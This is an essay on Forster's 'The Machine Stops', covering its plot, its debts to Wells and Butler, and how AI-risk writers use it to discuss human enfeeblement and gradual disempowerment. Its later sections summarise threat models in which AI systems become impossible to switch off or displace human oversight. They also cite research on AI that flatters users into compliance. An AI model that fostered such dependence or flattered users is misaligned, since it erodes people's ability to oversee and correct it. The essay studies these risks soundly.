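# E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the argument about dependence on machines

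## What happens in "The Machine Stops", and what was Forster answering?

"The Machine Stops" is a science-fiction story by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1879–1970). It is set in a distant future where almost everyone lives underground, alone, in identical rooms. One worldwide system, the Machine, supplies their air, food, light, medicine, transport and conversation. Nobody understands the whole of it, so when it breaks down nobody can repair it, and the population dies.

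Forster published the story in November 1909 in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review*, between his novels *A Room with a View* (1908) and *Howards End* (1910). It runs to a little over 12,000 words, so some people call it a long short story and others a novella, as Seton Hill University's *Nov. 1, 1909* notes. Most of Forster's fiction is realistic social commentary, with a few fantasies among the short stories. LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* counts this as the only science fiction he published, though the term did not yet exist in 1909, according to Classics of Science Fiction's *When Did E. M. Forster's The Machine Stops Become Science Fiction* (2020).

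Forster reprinted the story twice. He put it first in *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories* (1928), and in a prefatory note he dated all the book's stories to before 1914 and said he was unlikely to write more like them. In 1947 it was included in a collected edition of his short fiction, published in London as *Collected Short Stories* and in New York as *The Collected Tales*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Forster, E M*. The story's reputation has risen since the early 1990s, when internet theorists took it up as a forecast of virtual reality and the World Wide Web, as March-Russel recounts in *When the Machine Stops*.

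### The plot

Part I, "The Air-Ship", opens on Vashti, a woman sitting in an armchair in a small hexagonal room. She is about five feet tall, with a face as white as a fungus and no teeth or hair. Buttons in the walls bring her food, clothing, music, literature and hot baths. She knows several thousand people, whom she sees and hears through a glowing plate, and she spends her days trading "ideas" with them and giving ten-minute lectures on the history of music. Her son Kuno calls from the other side of the earth and asks her to visit, because he wants to talk to her without the Machine in between. Vashti does not understand why, since she can already see him on the plate, though the image is too coarse for her to be sure whether he looks sad.

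Each room contains one book, the Book of the Machine, a manual that tells its owner which button to press in any situation. The Central Committee, which nominally governs the Machine, publishes it. Vashti consults it for air-ship times, and when she is sure nobody is watching she kisses it three times and murmurs "O Machine!" She has also read in it that the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth". She puts off the journey as long as she can. When she pleads illness, a medical apparatus drops out of the ceiling and doses her.

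Vashti finally goes by air-ship. The ships still run exactly on time because it is easier to keep the service going than to stop it, but they are mostly empty, since every place on earth is now like every other. On the gangway a man drops his Book. The floor at home would have lifted it back to him, but here he feels the muscles of his arm and boards without picking it up, and Vashti treads on its pages as she follows. When she stumbles away from a ray of sunlight, the attendant steadies her with a hand and then has to apologise, because people no longer touch one another. The ship passes over the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, but Vashti finds no ideas in any of them and has the blinds closed.

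In Part II, "The Mending Apparatus", Kuno tells Vashti that the Committee has threatened him with Homelessness, which he would not say through the Machine. Homelessness is the death penalty. The authorities put the offender out on the surface without protection, and the outer air kills him. Vashti is puzzled, because anyone with a permit and a respirator can legally visit the surface. Kuno's offence was finding his own way out.

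He had begun by pacing the railway platform outside his room until he again understood "near" and "far" as distances he could walk, and he concluded that "Man is the measure." Then he reasoned that the workmen who built the city must have needed ventilation shafts, searched the topmost tunnels, and found a gap in the tiles. He exercised for days, until he could hang by his hands and hold out a pillow at arm's length for many minutes. He climbed the shaft in darkness and jumped for the handle of the stopper that sealed it. The air pressure below blew him and the stopper out into a grassy hollow in Wessex, in the south of England.

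The upper air made him bleed from the nose and ears. He survived because the Machine's own air was pouring out of the shaft and collecting in the hollow, where he could lie at the bottom and breathe it. Towards evening he got to the top of the bank and saw some low, colourless hills, which moved him more than anything in his life. He did not notice that air had stopped flowing from the shaft. The Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, had closed the hole in the tunnel and was now coming for him. Long white worms slid out of the shaft and dragged him down, along with everything movable in the hollow, including the ferns and brushwood. He woke in his room, with friends calling to ask whether he had had any new ideas.

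Vashti tells Kuno that nothing higher than ferns can live on the surface. He answers that he saw a woman there, who came when he cried for help and died when a worm pierced her throat. Vashti concludes that he is mad and goes home. Kuno is the only witness to the surface people, both in this scene and at the end, so Forster never settles whether they exist. If Kuno is right, they live in air that cripples him. SF Encyclopedia attributes this to evolution, which has begun to change the people underground, but Forster gives no cause.

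Part III, "The Homeless", covers the following years. The Committee abolishes respirators, which ends visits to the surface. People had worshipped the Machine privately, as Vashti did, but now they do so openly as a religion. The Committee never carries out its threat against Kuno and instead moves him to a room near his mother's. One day he calls her and says, in the dark, "The Machine stops."

She laughs. But the music she lectures on has developed gasping sighs, and when she complains, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises only to see to them shortly. Artificial fruit arrives mouldy, bath water stinks, and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People protest at each fault and then get used to it. Then beds fail to appear all over the world. The loss of sleep is harder to get used to, and people talk of sabotage and war, until the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus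 needs repair. The light fades and the air turns foul. Then, without further warning, the whole communication system goes dead.

Vashti is lecturing at the time and notices only that nobody applauds. The silence frightens her because she has heard the Machine's hum since birth, and the silence alone kills many thousands. She opens her door on a tunnel full of people screaming and fighting, shuts it, and prays to her Book as the light goes out. Then she hits the switch by chance and the door opens again. By now the people in the tunnel are dying quietly. She hears Kuno weeping in the dark and crawls to him over the bodies. They touch, and talk without the Machine, and he assures her that people are living among the mist and ferns. She fears that "some fool will start the Machine again". He says no, humanity has learnt its lesson. An air-ship crashes down through the city, and they see scraps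 of open sky for a moment before it kills them both.

### One of the heavens of H. G. Wells

Forster said in print what had provoked the story, though the wording differs between editions. LitCharts quotes the introduction to the *Collected Short Stories*, where he calls it "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells". Mukai (2010), in *E.M.フォースターのS.F.「機械は止まる」*, translates the same phrase from his preface into Japanese. Kohn (1996), in *The Machine Stops*, works from the New York edition of 1947 and quotes the more combative "a counterblast to one of the heavens", as does Temporary Culture's *E. M. Forster. The Eternal Moment. 1928*. The prefatory note to the New York edition of 1928 does not mention Wells.

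Forster doesn't name a book in either version, which leaves room for guessing. LitCharts suggests *The Time Machine* or *A Modern Utopia*. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, proposes *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), in which Londoners live in a many-levelled underground society with a vast rail network. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) says "probably" *A Modern Utopia*. SF Encyclopedia names the same book without qualification and says Forster acknowledged it, which goes further than his preface does.

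Mukai does not identify the book, but remarks that Wells's futures are not always cheerful, and that the humans of *The Time Machine* have degenerated into two races, a pretty one above ground and an ugly one below. The word "heaven" does not fit that future. It better fits *A Modern Utopia*, which proposed a good society and was recent when Forster wrote, having been serialised in the *Fortnightly Review* in 1904 and 1905. Flaherty (2020) makes the fullest case for this book in *The Machine Stops*, an article in the journal *History*, arguing that Forster answered it "at almost every level". Flaherty calls the critique "esoteric" and bases the case on how closely the two works match. *A Modern Utopia* is therefore by far the best candidate, though the identification is an inference. Glenn's suggestion may still explain some of the story's setting, since Forster seems to have borrowed freely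 from Wells's darker fiction to attack his hopeful book. SF Encyclopedia compares the story's manner to that of *The Time Machine*, and its feeble, brain-heavy people to the future humans of Wells's 1893 article "The Man of the Year Million".

*A Modern Utopia* proposed a rational World State that would run society on something like the principles of a machine, to reduce pain, fear and anxiety. On Flaherty's account, Wells expected its citizens to be healthy and vigorous, to travel regularly, and to grow in intelligence and personal initiative. He also wanted the state to intervene in family life, and he allowed for euthanasia and for the expulsion of people who would not fit in. Forster's story has many of the same features but presents them as bad. Travel is so easy that it is pointless, and the ships fly empty. The state takes children from their mothers into public nurseries and later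 assigns them rooms anywhere on earth. Vashti asks for euthanasia after a bad lecture, and the Machine refuses because deaths may not outnumber births. The state also expels people, which it calls Homelessness.

Nothing in Wells's plan, then, calls for people to sit alone in armchairs. Forster was predicting where such a plan would lead, and Flaherty also reads him this way, saying that Forster thought Wells a poor judge of unintended consequences. An admirer of *A Modern Utopia* can fairly reply that Forster has described a different society. Whether that reply works depends on whether Wells's society could believably turn into Forster's, and a parody of the end result cannot show that by itself.

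### Butler's machines

An older book comes closer to explaining how machines might come to control people. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery after one of their scholars argued that machines were evolving and would eventually become the masters of mankind. In the preface to a revised edition, Butler recalled that the first part he wrote was an article, "Darwin among the Machines", which he published under the name Cellarius in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863.

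Forster knew *Erewhon*. On 9 April 1905, while working in Germany as a tutor for the novelist Elizabeth von Arnim, he wrote to his mother that his employer had lent him the novel and that he was enjoying it. UK RED, a database of historical reading experiences, reproduces the line from his published letters. *A Modern Utopia* appeared as a book that year, four years before "The Machine Stops". Whether Forster's story owes a debt to Butler has to be judged from the texts. The evidence there is good, beginning with the title Butler gave his scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines".

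In Butler's *Erewhon*, the scholar argues that people already depend on machines to survive. If they lost every machine, down to knives and clothing, and all knowledge of how to make more, he says, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. A few wretched survivors might linger, but within a year or two they would be worse than monkeys. He concludes that it is too late to abolish machinery altogether, but that people should destroy as many machines as they can spare, "lest they should tyrannize over us even more completely". He thinks the danger is hard to resist because the people who use machines most do best at every step, so machines gain their hold by being useful and need no hostile intentions.

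Forster keeps Butler's idea of dependence and gradual loss of mastery but disagrees about what people are without machines. Butler's scholar calls even the soul "a machine-made thing". He argues that people think and feel as they do because of the work machines have done on them, and that without machines there is hardly a human being left. Forster's narrator, lamenting the dying city, compares the Machine to a garment that did no harm so long as people could take it off and live by the body and soul they had before it. Butler therefore treats the survivors as brutes, while Forster makes his, out in the ferns, the story's only hope. Kuno, on his way into the shaft, feels that humanity exists "without clothes" and that its tubes and buttons are no part of it. Readers who share the scholar's view of human nature will find that feeling a fantasy, and Forster weakens his case by giving the surface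 people no tools, shelter or way of life that anyone could examine.

### Dependence, enfeeblement and subordination

Interesting Literature describes the story as an analysis of "our over-reliance upon, and eventual subordination to, modern technology". Over-reliance and subordination are different conditions, and the white, toothless bodies in the armchairs are evidence of a third condition, physical decline. Each deserves a separate word because a society could suffer from one and escape the others.

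*Dependence* means being unable to do without a system, whether or not it has done harm. The clearest case is Kuno in the hollow. He hates the Machine and has trained himself until he is stronger than his neighbours, but he still has to keep crawling back to the pool of air it made.

*Enfeeblement* is the loss of bodily or mental abilities because machines do the work that used to maintain them. The man on the gangway cannot pick up his Book because a floor has always done it for him. But disuse only partly explains such weakness in the story. The authorities also kill at birth any infant who promises to be strong, a policy that could exist without labour-saving machinery.

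*Subordination* means serving a system's needs instead of one's own ends. In the story, for example, the beds fail, and a famous lecturer tells his audience to do without them and wait patiently for the Mending Apparatus to recover. He says he is sure the Machine would want this, and they applaud.

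## How does the Machine come to rule the people who built it?

In "The Machine Stops", people build the Machine to serve them and end up serving it. This happens without a conquest, through a series of changes that most of them welcome. Forster scatters these changes through the story, often in asides by the narrator, and readers have to put them in order.

### Staying in and growing weak

The Machine's rule starts with deliveries. The tunnels and lifts that Vashti uses on her journey are older than the Machine, and an earlier civilisation used them to carry people to things. Vashti has studied that civilisation and thinks it misunderstood the system, which should bring things to people. She finds it funny that anyone ever travelled for a change of air instead of changing the air at home. When everything comes to the room and every city is alike, people have no practical reason to go anywhere,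 and the habit of staying in turns into fear. Vashti has not seen the tunnel outside her door since her last child was born, and when the wall opens on it she shrinks back inside.

The Machine's convenience gives Vashti no leisure. March-Russel observes that people have less time as they hand more tasks to the Machine. At the start of the story, Vashti allows Kuno five minutes. When she takes calls again after three minutes of isolation, bells and speaking-tubes fill the room with questions about the new food and requests for ideas. Someone this busy is unlikely to ask what the arrangement is for.

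People's bodies weaken from disuse, and society then makes that weakness its standard. The authorities kill strong infants, and the narrator explains why with heavy sarcasm. An athlete would be unhappy underground without trees to climb and rivers to bathe in, so it would be no kindness to let him live. The authorities also decide who has children. The man who drops his Book on the gangway is returning from Sumatra, where they had sent him to father children. When Kuno, who is strong enough to climb a ventilation shaft, asks to be a father, the Committee refuses.

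Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, calls the killing of strong infants artificial selection and thinks Forster confuses it with evolution in general. She also notes that Kuno builds the muscle for his climb fairly quickly, which suggests that the weakness is still more cultural than biological. If she is right, the killing of strong infants matters a good deal to the argument, because exercise can reverse the effects of one person's disuse but not those of generations of breeding.

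In the final scene, Vashti's buttons and screens fail and she has little else to rely on, so it is hard to maintain that they enhance her body. Some readers will still not accept that she has declined. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, notes that a transhumanist, who welcomes technological additions to the body, could say that the buttons and screens enhance her body by extending it.

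### Tenth-hand ideas and the closed exit

Early in the story, a lecturer on the sea has put on a respirator and gone to look at the sea. After the Committee abolishes respirators, a few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject, but they then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from older lectures.

One of the most advanced lecturers says that ideas should be "second-hand, and if possible tenth-hand", because direct observation disturbs them. He tells his audience not to learn about the French Revolution itself, but to learn what he thinks that Enicharmon thought that Urizen thought about it, through a chain of eight minds that ends with Carlyle and Mirabeau. He looks forward to a colourless generation that will picture the Revolution as if the French of 1789 had already lived under the Machine.

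Seegert takes this partly as a joke at the expense of academics, which it is, but it is also essential to the argument. Commentators who rely only on one another can correct each other's opinions, but they cannot discover that something in the outside world has changed. Vashti reasons like the lecturer when Kuno says there are people on the surface. She asks whether any air-ship has detected them and whether any lecturer has dealt with them. Kuno has to say no to both, but he has just told her that nobody ever looks out of an air-ship.

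The idea that the surface is dead is therefore itself tenth-hand, and summaries of the story often repeat it as fact. *The Machine Must Be Stopped* (Titi, 2025) calls the surface uninhabitable but also expects the people living there to rebuild the world. Grass, ferns and brushwood grow in the hollow where Kuno comes out. Only he reports seeing people, but other details fit his account. The shafts he searched for date from a time when workmen breathed the outer air. He also calls the surface people "the Homeless", which suggests that some of the people the authorities expelled survived, and Jonsson reads it that way.

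Seegert infers that the surface has enough oxygen to support people, but that lungs used to the Machine's air can no longer breathe any other. The abolition of respirators removes the only legal way to find out what the surface is like and, on this reading, any chance of getting used to it gradually.

### Why nobody can mend the Machine

The narrator says that people served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a worker knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's. The Machine's designers are dead, but they left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion. No one can put the portions together. This differs slightly from the common description, which Titi also gives, that the knowledge of how to repair the Machine has been lost. When the light begins to fail, the authorities ask the people of Sumatra to familiarise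 themselves with the workings of the central power station, which is in France.

For a long time this does no harm, because the Mending Apparatus works. It closes Kuno's gap in the tunnel within a day. When Vashti complains about her music, she says that things are always put right at once, and as far as she knows, that is true. Because repairs are so reliable, people have no reason to maintain their skills or keep spares in case the repairs stop.

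People have also been fitting themselves to the Machine since long before it went wrong. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but she does not complain, because beds are the same size all over the world and offering another size would mean vast alterations to the Machine. When real faults appear, she and her friends adjust to those too, until Vashti hears the gasping sighs in her music as part of the melody. Each adjustment does damage, because complaints seem to be the only warning the authorities get, and people stop complaining while the faults are still small. By the time the beds fail, which people cannot get used to, the breakdown is worldwide.

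Complaints about the Machine lead back to the body that failed to fix it. When Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, she threatens to go to the Central Committee. She is told that the Central Committee receives no personal complaints and that she must complain through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether anyone else has complained, but the question is "unmechanical" and the Committee refuses to answer it, so she cannot learn from the authorities how widespread the fault is. People without beds later meet the same response, until the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Any self-repairing system can have this problem, and the usual solution is for someone who understands the system to step in, but the division of labour has left the Machine without such a person.

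People begin worshipping the Machine openly before the faults appear. Believers pray to whichever part impresses them most, such as the lifts or the blue plates, and ask it to intercede with the Machine as a whole. Officially the Machine is still a human invention, and everyone avoids the word "religion". Worship makes a warning that the Machine is failing sound like blasphemy. Vashti tells a friend that Kuno's warning would be impious if it were not mad. In the last panic people spend their strength praying to their Books, though by then they understand so little that it is hard to say what else would have helped. The religion probably stops them from seeing the collapse coming, but makes less difference to whether they can prevent it.

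### A Committee without control

The people in the story have a government, which an essay in UnHerd describes as a set of worldwide technocratic bodies that are supposed to keep the Machine in working order. It can be brutal. After a Great Rebellion, the authorities expelled the rebels and left their bones round the exits as a lesson. The Committee also outlawed the racing aeroplanes in which an earlier civilisation had tried to keep pace with the sun. When the beds fail, people say that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, but there is no such person in the story.

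The Central Committee does not choose the direction in which society moves. The narrator says that it announced the end of respirators and the return of religion, but no more caused them than kings caused war. It yielded to "some invincible pressure" whose source nobody knew, and when it had satisfied that pressure, another took its place. The narrator adds that it is convenient to call this progress.

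Some of the pressure comes from the public. Advanced thinkers already considered visits to the surface vulgar, and the lecture on tenth-hand ideas won tremendous applause because it expressed what the audience felt. The narrator's explanation conflicts with Seegert's claim that the Machine bans respirators to combat rebels like Kuno, though that is a natural guess because the ban follows Kuno's escape.

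Public opinion is not in control either, as the air-ships show. They were built in an age when people still liked to look at the world, so they have many skylights, which the passengers now hate. The ships keep flying empty because stopping them would be harder. After respirators are abolished, people want to abolish the air-ships too. Nobody in the story argues against this, and a tyrant could have ordered it, but the flights continue because the ships have "somehow worked themselves into the Machine's system". One of them finally crashes into the city and kills Vashti and Kuno, long after the service has lost its purpose.

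### Does the Machine have aims of its own?

Kuno talks as if the Machine rules people. "The Machine develops—but not on our lines," he tells his mother. He says that people exist only as blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that it would let them die if it could work without them. His account of the Mending Apparatus is just as sinister, because his respirator vanishes before he sees what has taken it.

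Several critics read the Machine more or less literally as a power that takes control of its makers. According to Seegert, Gorman Beauchamp's essay "Technology in the Dystopian Novel" treats the Machine as an autonomous force that becomes an agent once people have created it. Beauchamp calls its rule "sovereignty through dependency", and Titi quotes him asking whether people can "keep the slave from becoming the master". Şentürk (2023), in *E. M. Forster’ın “Makine Duruyor” Öyküsünde Teknososyal Bireyler ve ‘Prometheusçu Utanç’*, goes furthest by treating the Machine as an example of the "technological singularity", an idea from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Şentürk explains this as the potential of a man-made machine to use its superior intellect to turn on its creator.

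The text gives little sign that the Machine is a superior intellect. It never argues with or outwits anyone, and when it begins to fail it has no plan for saving itself. The white worms that drag Kuno down behave like a repair routine. They arrive after he has broken a seal, and they also take ferns, which a creature hunting him would have no use for. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, Alastair Benn remarks that the radiant atmosphere of the rooms depends on these disgusting worms, which fits the view that they do maintenance.

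A person or a committee is often behind what the Machine seems to want. The Committee refuses Kuno's request to be a father, and in the next sentence the narrator says that his "was not a type that the Machine desired to hand on". The medical apparatus that drops on Vashti comes because Kuno has telegraphed her doctor, though it looks automatic. People in this society say "the Machine" when they mean a rule, an official, or what everybody does.

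The narrator blames people. Humanity, "in its desire for comfort, had over-reached itself", and the narrator describes it at the end as dying in garments it made itself. Jonsson similarly explains the Machine's rule without supposing that the Machine schemes. In this reading, people have adapted to one narrow and inflexible niche and shut out everything beyond it, and their society has become more concerned with perpetuating the Machine than with protecting them. Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, also faults human thinking, and treats the Machine as a figure for a "logic of domination", the hierarchical reasoning that people use to justify exploiting nature and women. Prospect's *Stop the machine* says that Forster is less interested in technology than in a society obsessed with keeping people safe. Comfort fits the text better than safety, since people stop visiting the surface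 mainly because they find it vulgar and get no ideas there.

This second group of critics has the better case, but most of Kuno's speech holds even if they are right. A system with no goal can still develop in ways nobody chose, as the air-ships do, and it can let people die without any intent to harm them. Kuno's position may even be worse than it would be under a scheming Machine, because he has no enemy to bargain with or overthrow. He admits that his only remedy is to keep telling people that he has seen the hills of Wessex.

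### The argument as premises

Forster never lays out his argument formally. Put as premises, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The Machine brings people whatever they want, so they stop going out to get it.
2. People who never go out lose the strength and the first-hand knowledge they would need to live without the Machine, and their society comes to prefer them that way.
3. As workers divide the running of the Machine into smaller and smaller parts, nobody understands the whole.
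4. People adjust to whatever the Machine does, faults included, and come to revere it, so they stop pressing for changes.
5. Nobody, including the Central Committee, can redirect or repair the system as a whole.
6. Therefore people live as the Machine requires and no longer for ends of their own.
7. Air, food, light and everything else they need come from one network, and they have no fallback.
8. Sooner or later the network fails in a way that its own repair system cannot put right.
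9. Therefore the people who depend on it die.

Either conclusion, subordination (6) or death (9), could be true without the other. A Machine that never broke down would keep Vashti in her armchair for ever, alive and subordinated. Forster evidently thinks that would be bad enough, since he has Kuno tell her "it is we who are dying" years before the first fault. Conversely, a free and critical people who worshipped nothing and killed no infants would still suffocate if all their air came from one plant and it stopped.

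People die when the Machine stops because they all depend on a single network, and Forster takes care to establish this. One power station in France supplies the system, and communications fail all over the world at the same moment. Vashti's door still opens at the end because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. The people on the surface, if Kuno really saw them, are safe from the collapse because they need nothing from the Machine.

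## How have writers on AI risk used the story?

Writers on AI risk have mostly borrowed the part of Forster's argument that comes before the breakdown, in which people stop learning to do what machines do for them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has used the story most directly. Sam Harris (2016) listed it as the story discussed in Russell's appearance on his podcast, and Russell wrote about it in print three years later.

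### Russell on enfeeblement

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about keeping control of machines more capable than people, summarises the story and quotes Kuno's speech about blood corpuscles at length. Its index lists the passage under "enfeeblement of humans problem". Russell calls the Machine an "intelligent infrastructure", which makes it more intelligent than it is in Forster's story. He also cuts Kuno's complaint that the Machine develops "not on our lines", though most of his book is about loss of control. He seems to use the story to illustrate a different problem, which is what happens to people when machines work well and do as people ask.

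Russell's own argument starts from the effort people have put into education. He estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching. This effort was necessary because civilisation could continue only in human minds, and books are of no use until somebody reads them. Machines that can run a civilisation by themselves remove the practical reason for it. Once that reason is gone, Russell thinks, the decline in learning will be very hard to reverse.

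In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to solve pressing problems, Russell explains why he does not expect curiosity to keep people learning once competent people are no longer needed. He says children who grow up in the wild do not write poetry or try to learn physics, so scientific curiosity must come from culture. Our culture rewards learning with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes, and he thinks it does so mainly because things fall apart without competent people. Without that need, the culture of learning could decay "very rapidly". He calls "The Machine Stops" a good exploration of the result. The Machine looks after everyone, nobody has a useful job, and the most useful thing people can think of to do is listen to online lectures. Russell considers this loss of purpose a disaster, as nuclear war and climate change would be.

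Chess is an awkward case for this argument, because people still study the game hard even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But Russell's worry still stands if people keep studying chess and too few go on learning the dull and difficult things that keep a civilisation running.

Forster's story only partly fits Russell's account. Some of its people have useful jobs, such as the air-ship attendant and the workers who each look after a portion of the Machine. Their culture also still rewards learning, although the ideas it applauds are tenth-hand and nobody can test them. A society like theirs could keep awarding prizes long after the winners had stopped being competent, and nobody who looked only at the prizes would notice.

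Russell partly accepts the obvious reply that well-designed machines would prevent human decline. In the interview he says that a properly designed machine would sometimes tell people to tie their own shoelaces, as a parent does. In the book he is less confident, because "myopic, lazy humans may disagree" with a machine that refuses to help. He describes a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person ruin something they all share. Years of study seem pointless to anyone whose machines already have the skill, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy.

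Russell therefore thinks the solution is "cultural, not technical". He wants a movement that teaches people to value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence, and he compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He admits that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with the help of superintelligent machines. Sparta is an awkward model, because Forster's narrator compares the Machine's killing of strong infants to the Spartan custom of leaving weak ones to die on Mount Taygetus, presenting both as ways of fitting people to their surroundings. Russell proposes nothing of that kind, but he doesn't say who would decide what people ought to want, and relying on superintelligent machines to change people's preferences would deepen the dependence he wants to reduce.

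### Enfeeblement as a category of risk

Soon after *Human Compatible*, surveys of AI risk began to include enfeeblement. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, define "human enfeeblement" as people becoming physically or mentally weaker "as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems". They call it a serious risk to the value of human society, but their main concern is what weakened people might do. People and institutions with poor judgement may mismanage the hazardous technologies left by earlier generations, which can lead to catastrophe even if no machine breaks.

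Critch and Krueger recommend agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, social skills and physical health, so that somebody would notice a general decline. Forster's story supports setting such measures early, since Vashti's society has come to see strength in a baby as a defect. Critch and Krueger also warn that progress on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to serve its user's goals and interests, could make enfeeblement worse, because people hand more tasks to systems that serve them well.

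Later surveys add other causes. *AI Deception* (2023) suggests that people may stop challenging systems that tell them what they want to hear, and become "dulled, compliant" users. Forster did not foresee this kind of flattery. When Vashti complains, his Machine does nothing to please her, and its committees refer her back to where she started.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describe a spiral of growing dependence on AI. Each decision to hand a task to AI is reasonable, but people lose skills as they delegate more, which gives them more reason to delegate. They may also lose the ability to tell when the AI's advice is bad. Meanwhile, organisations automate decisions about hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, so individuals can no longer appeal to an official with the discretion to help them. Grey and Segerie suggest that going back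 may eventually become practically impossible, even if everybody can see the danger.

Neither Critch and Krueger nor Grey and Segerie mention Forster where they discuss enfeeblement. Their accounts resemble his but show no sign of drawing on him. None of these surveys settles the empirical question of whether machines weaken people in this way.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition drives delegation, a cause Forster leaves out. Companies and armed forces that refuse to hand decisions to cheaper and faster AI systems lose to those that do. People check the systems' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a mistake they drop the checks to save money. Forster's people trust the Mending Apparatus for much the same reason, but they have no competitors, since one Machine serves the whole world. They give up their independence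 because they like being comfortable. Hendrycks is closer to Butler, whose machines gain their hold on people because those who use them most do best. The difference affects the remedy, because someone who dislikes comfort can exercise, as Kuno does, but a company that gives up a competitive advantage may go out of business.

### When the ship keeps working

Russell illustrates enfeeblement with *WALL-E*, Pixar's 2008 animated film, and so do Grey and Segerie. Its humans have left a ruined Earth for a luxurious spaceship, where robots do all the work and the passengers, too fat to walk easily, travel in floating chairs. Like Vashti, they sit in front of screens and are helpless without machines, but their ship has worked for centuries.

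Russell imagines a cruise that "goes on forever", which removes one of Forster's two conclusions. Because the passengers do not die, Russell has to show that their way of life is itself bad, and persuade people who might be perfectly content that they have lost something. Forster can avoid that dispute if he needs to, because even a reader who envies Vashti's comfort will not want to suffocate. Russell's passengers also get no warnings, because their ship keeps working, whereas Vashti hears her music go wrong.

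Russell says the endless cruise is "exactly as envisaged" in *WALL-E*, but in the film the cruise ends. The captain becomes curious about Earth, gets to his feet and switches off the autopilot, and the passengers go home to learn farming. The film is therefore more hopeful than Russell or Forster about how quickly people could recover.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) starts from Russell's cruise ship, without citing Forster, and tries to say what the contented passengers have lost. Rousse argues that the greater danger is losing the capacity to care, not the knowledge and autonomy that Russell treats as the main losses. By caring he means being involved with people and projects so that they matter. He treats it as a set of skills that people must practise: being open to what they did not expect, putting a vague concern into words, committing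 themselves without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. When an AI drafts the letter, picks the best option and arranges the meeting, people lose chances to practise. Rousse wants designers to build systems that help users do these things themselves, and to stop "catering" to what users ask for.

Vashti fits much of this description. The Himalayas and her son's wish to see her in person mean little to her. But Rousse also says that care is morally neutral, and that drug cartels care about their business. By that definition, Vashti cares a great deal about her lectures and the Machine. She seems to care about too few things, and the wrong ones, but saying so requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Rousse acknowledges that ethics must add further constraints, but his four skills do not supply that judgement.

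### Gradual disempowerment

Critch and Krueger list the economic displacement of humans as a separate danger from enfeeblement. They imagine companies that run without people and eventually form a self-sustaining economy, including the mines and forests that supply it. Humanity would then have nothing to trade and no leverage over what the companies did. Critch and Krueger trace the idea that such an economy could become unstoppable back to a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

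*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning from the economy to the state and culture. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation without any AI seizing power. Krueger co-wrote the paper with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and others.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that large institutions serve people partly because people have formal means of controlling them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and so have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. Cultures need people too, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to spread it, and this has limited how much harm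 ideologies could do.

AI then removes the need for people, one job at a time. A company that can replace its staff has less reason to pay wages, and people without wages have less influence as customers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and can police its citizens with machines has less to fear from ignoring those citizens. When AI systems produce most of the culture and pass it to one another, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for people.

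Losing influence over one of these systems also makes people lose influence over the others faster. For example, companies can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, while AI-made culture persuades voters that the change is normal. People who try to use one system to correct another are losing influence over both. This can happen even if every AI does exactly what the organisation running it wants.

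The step from losing leverage to losing control is the most open to dispute. People would still have votes and property, and societies already look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as the very old. Kulveit and colleagues think formal rights will weaken when nothing else supports them, particularly if competition punishes governments and companies that spend money on people. That is plausible, but depends on how strong the competition is. Voters who saw the danger while they still had power could also do a lot to limit it.

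### Forster's story against the thesis

Kulveit and colleagues do not mention or cite Forster, and later writers on gradual disempowerment do not seem to have discussed him either. But the two arguments have a lot in common. Neither involves a coup or leaves people like Kuno anyone to overthrow. Forster's Central Committee keeps its title and goes on making announcements while it yields to pressures nobody understands, much as a parliament might go on meeting in a disempowered society.

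Both arguments also depend on whether people can take back what they have handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the nominal right to withdraw a task from AI from the practical ability to do it. An organisation may have the legal authority to shut a system down but keep it running because it has no workable alternative. Critch and Krueger give the example of food distribution, where AI could become too embedded for anyone to switch it off. Forster's air-ships are a milder case, since they keep flying even though almost nobody wants them.

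The arguments differ on whether the machines need people. Kuno says of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". In the story, it still needs workers to tend its parts, and in Kuno's view their usefulness keeps them alive. Kulveit and colleagues start from the case where machines can work without people.

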